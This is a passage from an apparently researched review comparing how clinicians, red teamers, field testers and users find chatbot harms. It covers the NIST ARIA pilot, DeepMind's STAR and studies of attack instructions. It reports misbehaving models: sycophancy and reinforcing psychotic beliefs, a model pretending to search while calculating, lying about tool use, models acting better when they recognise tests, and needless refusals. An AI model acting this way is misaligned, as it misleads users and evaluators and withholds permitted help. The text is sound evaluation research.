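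Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds cannot represent a profession, and another study from the same year found much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations involving various levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. All three raters agreed on 336 of 450 judgements. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale.

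The main difference between the studies is probably the scoring guide. Bentley and colleagues broke each judgement into specific items, 30 in all, and gave raters feedback between batches. Under their guide, failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is a minor fault, so raters did not have to decide the question that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Their agreement shows that clinicians can apply a shared rule consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might have chosen a different one.

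Raters can be consistent without clinical training. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, drew up seven yes-or-no questions with the help of five clinicians. Two raters with no clinical background used the questions to assess replies to users with psychosis, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80. The clinicians who checked *DistressBench*'s scoring reached only 0.64 on their own yes-or-no criteria. They agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, because the instructions did not specify whether the reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in other ways.

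The subject matter probably affects agreement too. Reviewers of the answers about mouth ulcers reached an agreement of 0.855 on safety, perhaps because they are less likely to disagree on principle about ulcers than about despair.

### How companies use outside experts

OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 before its release, in an early period when companies mainly asked outside specialists to probe a finished model. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured testers with higher education or industry experience, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

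Microsoft has drawn on a much longer run of tests. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues from its red team argued that automation helps cover more risks but that people remain essential, partly because language models are unreliable judges of content in specialised fields such as medicine. Balazadeh and colleagues write that their workshop reinforces several of Microsoft's lessons.

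By 2026, experts were also setting standards for automated judges. At Scale AI and Spring Health, clinicians defined a good reply, and language models then applied that standard to thousands of outputs. Microsoft's doubt about automated judges looks less decisive when the judges have a written standard. In Rein and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.73 between a panel of three models and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between the clinicians themselves, but a majority vote of three judges has an advantage over any single rater. Bentley and colleagues found similar results overall, but their model judges missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

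This arrangement makes better use of scarce expertise, because a clinician writes a criterion once and a program can then check every new model against it. But the program can detect only the problems that somebody thought to write down. Draelos and colleagues make this criticism of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians had listed it as unsafe for that particular question. No list can cover every way to give bad medical advice, and a physician reading a new answer may notice a problem that the list omits.

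A minority of published red-teaming work relies on human testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Of these, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. The balance may be different inside companies, which do not publish everything they do.

### What these exercises can miss

Clinicians are expensive and busy, so the groups are small and the sessions are short. Balazadeh and colleagues' participants had about two hours, and many medical specialties were not represented. In the exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed, access ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

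Short sessions are especially likely to miss harms that build up over a conversation. As a supplement to *DistressBench*, testers held 20 adversarial conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each with a single model. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often flattery that kept the user engaged, and in half of them the model reinforced psychotic beliefs. Twenty deliberate attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often this happens to real users. But the multi-turn conversations in the main benchmark contain only about three user messages, and a test that short is unlikely to catch dependence that develops slowly.

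Organisers also shape the findings when they write the instructions. Chang and colleagues gave their teams four categories of harm before the event. Balazadeh and colleagues sorted the failures afterwards into categories such as sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving an automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions and keeping everything else the same. Across 22,500 attacks, success rates varied with the length and content of the instructions, and were lower when the instructions defined the harm explicitly. They conclude that coverage "is a design decision rather than a discovery". Their attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to doctors, but the conclusion hardly depends on the size. If organisers ask a psychiatrist about self-harm, the psychiatrist will probably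 not report that the chatbot is useless to someone who reads poorly.

Experts also have to imagine users unlike themselves. Chang and colleagues' prompts were all in English, and most of the printed ones are in a clinician's voice. Draelos and colleagues used ordinary people's questions but presented them with correct grammar and punctuation, and they list spelling mistakes and dialect as topics for later research. These exercises would have missed a failure that appears only when someone writes in dialect, like harm B in the invented example.

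In a study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians wrote profiles of people at various levels of suicide risk, some open about it and some guarded, and language models played them. When other clinicians read the conversations, their ratings of how much the user had disclosed matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. They judged the users' way of communicating to be "somewhat realistic". A chatbot is most likely to misread guarded users, so a test that portrays them badly is weakest on the most important cases.

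None of these exercises shows how often real users come to harm. Draelos and colleagues come closest, by applying the best chatbot's unsafe rate of 5% to the 43 million patients in the United States who ask a chatbot a medical question each month. This gives an estimate of more than two million unsafe answers. But they concede that people may ask chatbots different questions than they ask search engines. Only one physician judged each answer, and if physicians disagree about safety as psychiatrists do, another panel could have produced a noticeably different rate. Draelos and colleagues also expect that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they have no data on this.

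Findings also go out of date quickly. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months after the workshop, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had produced them.

### Whose knowledge counts as expertise

Nearly all evaluators in these exercises judged answers as professionals or medical students. People who want a wider evaluator pool argue that lived experience is also expertise. Someone who has been suicidal knows how they hinted at it and which replies made them stop talking, while a clinician must infer this from what patients choose to say.

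Jafari and colleagues' interviews lend this argument some support. A former patient may predict as well as a psychiatrist whether a reply would feel so cold that a person would close the chat. Whether a chatbot must keep repeating that it is not a professional depends on what users are entitled to. Medical training had not settled that question for three psychiatrists, so it is hard to see why their view should automatically outrank the users' view.

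The usual reply is that lived experience cannot replace technical knowledge, and the medical exercises contain many examples. Infants have died after their carers gave them water, so caring for a baby does not teach everyone that water can kill one. Having herpes does not teach a mother that milk from an affected breast is unsafe for her child, and Google's Gemini generated an answer that wrongly described it as safe.

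A mental health condition can also keep people from recognizing harmful advice while it lasts. Reese and colleagues describe a user who claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack by hostile forces. Meta's Llama treated the story as true and advised the user to put up a protective barrier. Someone who believed this might well welcome the advice but might see its danger at once after recovering, which is a reason to recruit people who have recovered from psychosis.

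The reply is right about matters of fact, such as what opioids in breast milk do to an infant's breathing. It is much weaker on how a model's answer comes across to a frightened person. Organisers who accept this still have to decide who should make which judgements. Bentley and colleagues invited people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts to comment on the scoring guide, along with researchers, clinicians and developers, but left the ratings to the six clinicians. Their study therefore cannot show whether people with that experience would have marked the same answers to the simulated users as harmful.

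## One set of applications tested both ways: the NIST pilot

The clinicians in the medical exercises judged answers that no comparison group of ordinary users saw. NIST came closer to a direct comparison when it put the same chatbots through red teaming and field testing in a pilot for the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

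### Three tasks and three kinds of test

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) let organisations choose at least one of three tasks for each application: discussing a television series without giving away later episodes, planning meals around a user's diet, or planning a trip. Every application had to go through a short script of fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing.

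The tasks stand in for more serious matters that NIST did not want to test directly. A chatbot that withholds a plot twist represents one that must withhold information about dangerous biological materials. The meal planner represents systems that serve some groups worse than others, and the travel planner represents systems that confidently give false information.

A guardrail could fail by allowing too much or by refusing too much. The television chatbot violated its guardrail if it revealed a spoiler or if it refused to discuss an episode the user had already seen.

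NIST gave the two groups of human testers different instructions. Red teamers had to "break" the guardrails, and their sheet gave examples of success, such as getting directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers had to imagine planning a meal or a trip of their own and keep chatting "until you feel that you have gotten the information that you need". Before each task, field testers also had a free session on any topic.

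The script had only three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel, but it covered some needs that testers can easily forget. One prompt was about how a route would change for a friend in a wheelchair, and another was about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease.

### Who took part

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, ran the red teaming with NIST in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. The organisers especially invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers. They ran the event online as a "capture the flag" contest, a format from computer security in which players score points for completing set challenges. The 30 highest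 scorers became the pool for a later in-person exercise.

Many of the people who took part in this public red teaming probably knew a good deal about AI, but they didn't need expertise in an application's subject, such as a dietitian's training for the meal planner. Kennedy and colleagues mention only three models, so the contest may not have covered all seven applications.

Far fewer than 457 people contributed to the published scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NIST staff about the scoring method, used questionnaire answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. NIST had earlier suggested that field tests in the programme might involve several thousand people, although the plan warned that the pilot would be much smaller than a full evaluation. With 19 testers, the formula for zero counts gives an upper limit of about 15%, so an application could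 still fail for one user in seven even if every field tester had a trouble-free session with it.

### What the annotators counted

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot. Of their 1,582 annotations, 964 were about risk, while only 62 were about how the conversations flowed and 65 were about the quality of the content.

When the annotators first considered whether a guardrail had failed, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. In another 111 cases they could not tell, even though the rules covered concrete matters such as television plots and food allergies. The remaining 223 annotations contain no verdict because an earlier answer had ruled one out.

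NIST counted 49 violations and 218 non-violations after calibration, in which annotators normally compare how they apply a rule and align their judgements. Violations made up 29% of the clear verdicts before calibration and 18% after it. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but the difference suggests that the failure rate depends considerably on how annotators read the rule.

These totals also combine all three kinds of test, so they cannot show whether red teamers or field testers elicited more violations. The risk scores for individual applications are more useful for that comparison.

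### How the risk score works

NIST's score runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Greenberg and colleagues converted every label and questionnaire answer to this scale and summarised the results for each question. They then combined the questions into one figure for the annotators' labels and another for the testers' perceptions. The score for red teaming or field testing is the mean of these two figures. The scripted test has only the annotators' figure, since an engineer typically ran the script and no user formed an impression.

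The overall score is the highest of the three, not their average. NIST published scores for three applications, each built on a different model.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

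Each kind of test gave the worst score for one of the three applications, so an organisation that relied on only one kind would have underestimated the risk of the other two. This supports using several methods, but only tentatively, because two of the three results are fragile.

The meal planner's score of 6.30 comes from the script, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that it is based on small samples. They offer three possible explanations for the gap between this score and the field testers' milder impressions. Users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the application may perform poorly on automated prompts sent one at a time, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The script lends some support to the second explanation, because several prompts open with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense without an earlier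 message.

Taking the highest score is cautious because a good result in one test cannot cancel out a bad result in another. But it can let the smallest and noisiest test determine the outcome, as happened here. Without the script, the meal planner's overall score would have been 3.39.

### Where users and annotators disagreed

The television chatbot's 4.29 depends on the field testers' own perceptions. For the other two applications, those perceptions were more favourable than the annotators' labels of the same kind of session.

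| Application | Field testers' perceptions | Annotators' labels of field tests |
|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| B: television without spoilers | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| C: meal planning | 2.03 | 3.56 |

Users may well have overlooked faults in the travel and meal plans. Someone planning a trip at a desk cannot tell whether the recommended bus runs, while an annotator has time to check. But the two columns also measure different things. The field testers rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, and said whether the chatbot had broken its guardrail. The annotators' labels included one for superfluous information, which scored about 7.4 for all three applications and raised the annotators' figures.

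The television chatbot's score of 5.00 for helpfulness appears to correspond to the middle of a seven-point scale, so the typical tester found it neither helpful nor unhelpful. Testers gave it the same score for completeness and satisfaction. They gave it 0.0 on spoilers, the best possible score, meaning the typical tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed any.

The annotators nevertheless gave the field tests of this chatbot 3.26 for guardrail violations. The chatbot may have been so cautious that it withheld harmless information, which would count as a violation and would also explain why users were unimpressed. Or it may have revealed spoilers that the testers did not recognise. Their instructions suggested asking about shows they had never seen, so they could not always tell which episode a plot detail came from. The published scores do not distinguish between these two explanations.

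The result also depends on Greenberg and colleagues' use of the median. The five questionnaire scores for the television chatbot were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.0, so the median is 5.00. The mean is 3.33, slightly below the annotators' 3.58. Using the mean would have lowered the chatbot's field-test score from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would have given the worst score. Field testing would then not have given the worst score for any application, and users would not have seen more risk than annotators in any of them.

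### Comparing the same labels

The score reflects red teamers' perceptions only through their answers to two questions, about how many of their attacks succeeded and how relevant the chatbot's information was. Field testers answered different questions, so the overall red-team and field-test scores are not strictly comparable, even for the same application. A fairer comparison uses the five labels that annotators applied in every kind of test.

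| Annotators' label | A: red team / field | B: red team / field | C: red team / field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not work as claimed | 2.11 / 0.72 | 3.19 / 2.29 | 3.15 / 1.88 |
| Answer did not address the query | 2.38 / 2.57 | 2.56 / 1.67 | 3.05 / 2.92 |
| Guardrail violation | 3.87 / 3.42 | 5.40 / 3.26 | 4.24 / 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 3.18 / 2.81 | 3.59 / 4.11 | 3.35 / 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 3.64 / 1.14 | 3.95 / 3.06 | 3.26 / 1.79 |
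| Average of the five | 3.04 / 2.13 | 3.74 / 2.88 | 3.41 / 2.84 |

On these labels, red teaming gives the worse average for all three applications and the worse score in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Scores for guardrail violations are worse under red teaming every time, as expected if telling people to break a guardrail makes them better at breaking it.

Out-of-date information is the main exception. It scores higher in field testing than in red teaming for the television chatbot and the meal planner, which is the pilot's best evidence, though weak, that ordinary use exposes faults that attackers miss. Under the 2024 plan, NIST picked the television series for red teamers while field testers chose their own, so the field testers may have raised subjects on which the chatbot's information was old. For the meal planner, it is unclear what would make a recipe out of date, so the label may have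 reflected something else.

NIST did not measure the uncertainty in any of these scores, and some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Scores on some labels also barely differ between applications. For example, superfluous information scored 4.69 in the red-team sessions of all three applications, even though they run on different models and do different jobs. The identical scores may reflect how two annotators used the scale more than how the chatbots behaved.

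### What the pilot cannot settle

The pilot's main limitation for learning who finds which harms is that NIST varied testers' instructions far more than their expertise. NIST recruited its red teamers through an open call, and none of the published scores compares professionals with laypeople. The red teamers were also competing in a contest, which gave them a reason to look for whatever scored points. A difference between their results and the field testers' could come from the instructions, the contest, the choice of topics or the kind of person who enrols in such an event.

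The applications cannot be ranked either, because their tasks differ as well as their models. The travel planner's lower score does not mean it is safer than the meal planner.

The scenarios are also very different from the social harms they represent. A user who has told a meal planner about a nut allergy can easily notice peanuts in a recipe, whereas racial bias may show only when someone compares answers, as in the medical exercises. Spoilers are a poor substitute for dangerous biological information because a determined attacker seeking the latter would bring specialist knowledge and far more patience.

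The pilot also could not detect harms that build up over time, because the plan required every application to return to the same starting state between sessions and left long-term modelling of users to later evaluations. All the scenarios were in English. The plan included the question of whether exposure to AI-generated information differs between demographic groups, but 19 field testers are too few to answer it.

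NIST's questionnaires covered several matters closer to social harm. NIST asked field testers whether they trusted the application, could rely on it and would act on its advice. It asked red teamers whether violations were obvious when they happened, which bears directly on recognition. It also asked them whether they had produced harmful outcomes outside the scenario, which bears directly on what the organisers had failed to anticipate. None of these answers entered the risk score, which covers only how well and how consistently an application does its job.

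### How much the wording of instructions matters

NIST compared two very different instructions, one to attack the applications and one simply to use them. Simulated attacks by Feffer, Qian and colleagues showed that smaller changes in wording matter too. In the exercises and methods these researchers reviewed, instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

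The 45 versions in their simulation came from five instruction texts that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each text for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the area, while the most detailed asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. The same model then turned each version into 100 attacks on each of five target models. Of these, 20,812 produced a usable result, and a separate model judged whether each had succeeded.

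Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples of harm and 14.4% when they did not. Definitions of harm were associated with a lower success rate (15.1% with them, 18.7% without). Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. Attacks succeeded more often with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%).

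The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. On the largest target model, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the vaguest instructions to 5.3% with the most specific. For psychological harm, across all five models, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. An organiser therefore cannot assume that more precise instructions will produce more findings.

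Switching the area of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31). If a developer reports a lower attack success rate than last year's, the model may have improved, or the instructions may have changed.

The five original texts differed in whether they had examples, so the apparent effect of examples could come from other differences between the texts. The measured features of the instructions explain only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeds. Every version told the attacker to attack, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a tester is free to behave like an ordinary user.

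The finding about examples matters most for NIST's pilot. The red-team sheet gave examples of the failures NIST wanted for each scenario, such as an impossible drive to Honolulu, and people who read that example will probably try other impossible routes. If human red teamers respond to examples as the simulated attacker did, the sheet increased the number of successful attacks and steered them towards failures NIST already had in mind. Different wording could plausibly have changed the gap between red-team and field-test averages on the shared labels, which was less than one point for every application.

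### NIST's guidance since the pilot

NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, is meant to help organisations design such tests themselves. It sets out the components of an evaluation in the style of the pilot.

NIST had released a more general draft in August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The name combines TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, with the ending used for sporting contests made up of several events. Under the framework, an organisation uses its objectives to decide which concepts it needs to measure, then assembles a set of "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on them. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

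In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, risk consultant Marks (2026) welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. Marks has seen organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The draft warns about the same danger under the name Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. It recommends combining several methods and testing in real-world conditions as well as on benchmarks.

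The flexibility that Marks praises can leave social harms overlooked, because an organisation that begins with its own objectives may never think of the people its product serves badly.

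## Comparing transcripts: what red teams tried and what users complained about

NIST's pilot varied the instructions and kept the applications the same. Another approach is to use existing transcripts to compare what red teamers typed with conversations that ordinary users objected to. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this in *STAR* while testing a new way to organise red teaming at Google DeepMind.

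### How STAR assigned attackers and judges

To keep red teamers from crowding into familiar or easy targets, STAR's organisers generated separate instructions for every conversation. A program filled in a template with up to five elements:

- a rule for the chatbot to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a situation to act out, such as looking something up
- a topic, which the tester chose
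- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each, with a proprietary model. All of them lived in the United States and wrote in English. The organisers paid them for their time, so they had no incentive to rush.

Weidinger and colleagues count both professional knowledge and lived experience as expertise, and they chose the judges accordingly. Medical professionals judged conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the judges normally belonged to the targeted group.

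Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations and added a third rating. The organisers kept all three ratings. 286 people worked as annotators or arbitrators, and many of them also red teamed.

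Annotators often disagreed about fiction. One defended a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice as "a story of resilience", while others thought a story containing stereotypes could promote them. They also disagreed about whether a disclaimer excuses a list of stereotypes, and whether an attacker who tricks the chatbot is to blame for its answer. Their overall chance-corrected agreement was 0.50. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, which is encouraging, but this finding comes only from reading sample explanations. Some of the disputes also came from vague rules that the organisers could have clarified.

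### Did belonging to the group matter?

STAR's organisers planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its own members and half from outsiders. They also gave some conversations to annotators from outside the group. In the table below, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference.

| Outcome | In-group | Out-group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
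| Attacker got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacker got it to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Annotator judged the hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotator judged the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

In-group attackers had no clear advantage. They did slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other, and chance could explain both differences. But the instructions specified which group to target, so the experiment could not show whether outsiders would have thought to target that group on their own, which the experts in the invented dialect example failed to do.

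Membership mattered more for recognizing violations. In-group annotators judged the hate speech rule broken nine percentage points more often than out-group annotators did, while the gap for stereotypes was small enough to be chance. For the two rules combined, the paper's text gives 45% for in-group annotators and 30% for the out-group, but the out-group figure in its tables is 38% or 39%. Even the higher figure is puzzling, because it is below the out-group figure for either rule alone, and a pooled figure should fall between the two. The hate speech result is therefore the safest to rely on, but only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both groups, so most of the comparison is between ratings of different conversations.

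In-group and out-group annotators also seemed to object to different things. In-group members more often marked "positive" stereotypes and indirect references to their group as violations. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more willing to accept a disclaimer. An organiser who hired only in-group annotators might catch more hate speech overall but miss some of what outsiders notice.

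Tests that targeted combinations of race and gender showed that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of women of colour, although it was no more likely to produce them about any one race or gender. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this pattern.

### Four sets of conversations on one map

To compare red teaming with real use, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sets. The first came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, in an exercise published in 2022, and the second from the public contest at DEF CON in August 2023, which covered eight models. The third was STAR's own. The fourth contained conversations from 2023 that users of a proprietary model had flagged because the model behaved undesirably.

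A language model converted each conversation into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that conversations with similar content got similar numbers. A second program reduced each list to two numbers, a position on a map, and a third grouped neighbouring points into 20 clusters. Reviewers read and named the clusters. The table shows the share of each set of conversations that fell into ten of these clusters.

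| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5.3% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% |
| Creative writing, sexual content | 4.8% | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Medical and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
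| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, but only 20 of 3,767 in Anthropic's set, 16 of 3,883 in DEF CON's and 52 of 3,976 in STAR's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of the conversations in Anthropic's set, but only 13 of the flagged ones. Almost half of the flagged conversations, but fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations, fell into three clusters: advice and recommendations, images and software, and conversations that ended with a chatbot unable to respond.

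The red-team sets differ greatly from one another as well as from the flagged conversations, so the comparison is weak evidence that red teamers look in one place while users have trouble in another. Overlap between two sets can be measured by taking the smaller of their shares in each of the 20 clusters and adding these up. The score is 100% if the sets have the same mix of topics and zero if they have no topics in common. By this measure, which is not in the paper but follows from its counts, the flagged conversations overlap with Anthropic's set by 30%, STAR's by 31% and DEF CON's by 45%. The three red-team sets overlap with each other by only 34% to 41%.

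The DEF CON conversations were closer in topic to users' complaints than to either of the other red-team exercises, although about a quarter of that overlap comes from the cluster of refusals. This may be partly because many of the DEF CON conversations were not attacks. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) read a sample from two DEF CON contests and a site where people shared ChatGPT conversations. Most of the sample consisted of things like general knowledge questions and tests of what the system could do.

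The differences between the red-team sets are probably due in large part to their instructions. STAR's testers produced so many conversations about race and gender because the organisers had asked for them. Weidinger and colleagues argue, largely from looking at the map, that open-ended instructions give no broader coverage than structured ones. The counts suggest that structured instructions did not broaden coverage either. The three largest clusters hold 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

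### From topics to harms

The four sets also differ in model, date, and what people could do with the chatbot. STAR's testers, for example, could not upload documents, which may partly explain why none of their conversations fell into the cluster on image analysis and software. The embedding may also have picked up differences in writing style between models and between testers and real users.

Advice may lead the flagged conversations because people ask for a lot of it. According to an OpenAI figure in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance accounts for 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide. The two categories are defined differently and the figures come from different years, so the closeness to the 30.1% for advice could be a coincidence. But with shares this similar, the map gives no reason to think advice goes wrong more often than other uses. The red teams' coverage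 is still a concern, because they hardly tested one of the most common uses of chatbots.

Users may also flag a conversation because it annoyed them. About 16% of the flagged conversations fell into the clusters for refusals and for chatbots that could not respond. Some refusals do harm, for instance to someone who needs medical information, but many only waste the user's time. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it used a language model to sort problems that Reddit users reported with seven chatbots. On average, 61.3% concerned whether the chatbot worked correctly and consistently. Safety made up 6.39% and fairness 4.52%.

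Users also have no reason to flag a harm they want, such as help with a malicious act, so the count of 13 is almost no guide to how much misuse took place. The victims may never have used the product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes. The girls could not flag this because they had no conversation with the app. Red teamers can find this failure by asking for such images, which is a strong argument for keeping these requests on the map even though they look unrepresentative.

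Conversations on the same topic can test different things. Medical subjects made up nearly the same share of the conversations users flagged as of Anthropic's and DEF CON's red-team conversations, but a tester's question about self-harm may sound nothing like a suicidal person's. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, points out that people often express such risks indirectly or over a long conversation, and that many safety tests use small sets of prompts whose resemblance to users' language is unknown.

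The STAR paper is also unclear about who flagged the real conversations. According to its text and appendix, users did, but a caption credits the authors. If the caption were right, the fourth set would reflect the developers' idea of a failure rather than the users'.

### Test prompts and real traffic since STAR

More recent work finds that test prompts still differ from ordinary requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times more similar to each other than to the real queries, depending on whether the comparison used shared words or embeddings. Kaur notes that the real queries were a sample of ordinary use. The test prompts might still resemble what real attackers type, and no large public collection of real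 attacks exists to check this.

When a test of n prompts finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt tested. If a chatbot handles a thousand requests for bomb recipes without a failure, that result puts no upper bound on how often it gives bad advice about benefits.

OpenAI has tested whether more representative prompts lead to better predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a new one. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3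 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

They compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real users' prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so this is evidence about how evaluators select prompts, not who writes them. It is still the clearest sign that a collection of known failures, though useful for finding weaknesses, poorly predicts what will happen after release.

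Predicting the exact rate was harder. The replayed conversations gave more accurate predictions than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real system, which they think engineers can fix.

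Replaying ordinary conversations is also a poor way to find rare but severe harms. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the company still considers red teaming necessary.

Models are also less likely to recognise real conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during tests. But many of the traditional tests were easy to spot because they looked like exams or coding exercises, so the share classified as tests may be lower for conversations with human red teamers.

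Unrepresentative prompts can lead to similar conclusions to ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had models from several companies answer ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and ranked the models by how often a judge found a problem. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

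Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a model's general tendency to misbehave, which also appears under pressure, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the rare dangers it was built to find. Either way, a developer who only wants to know which of two models is safer overall may learn much the same from both kinds of prompt, but an overall ranking does not show which harms to fix.

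## Rating experiments: who judges an output harmful

Transcripts from red teamers and users differ partly because the two groups typed different prompts. In rating experiments, researchers show the same outputs to different people and compare their verdicts, so differences in prompts cannot explain a gap between groups. STAR's comparison of in-group and out-group annotators only partly met this condition, because most of its conversations had annotators from just one of the two groups.

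### Policy experts and a diverse crowd

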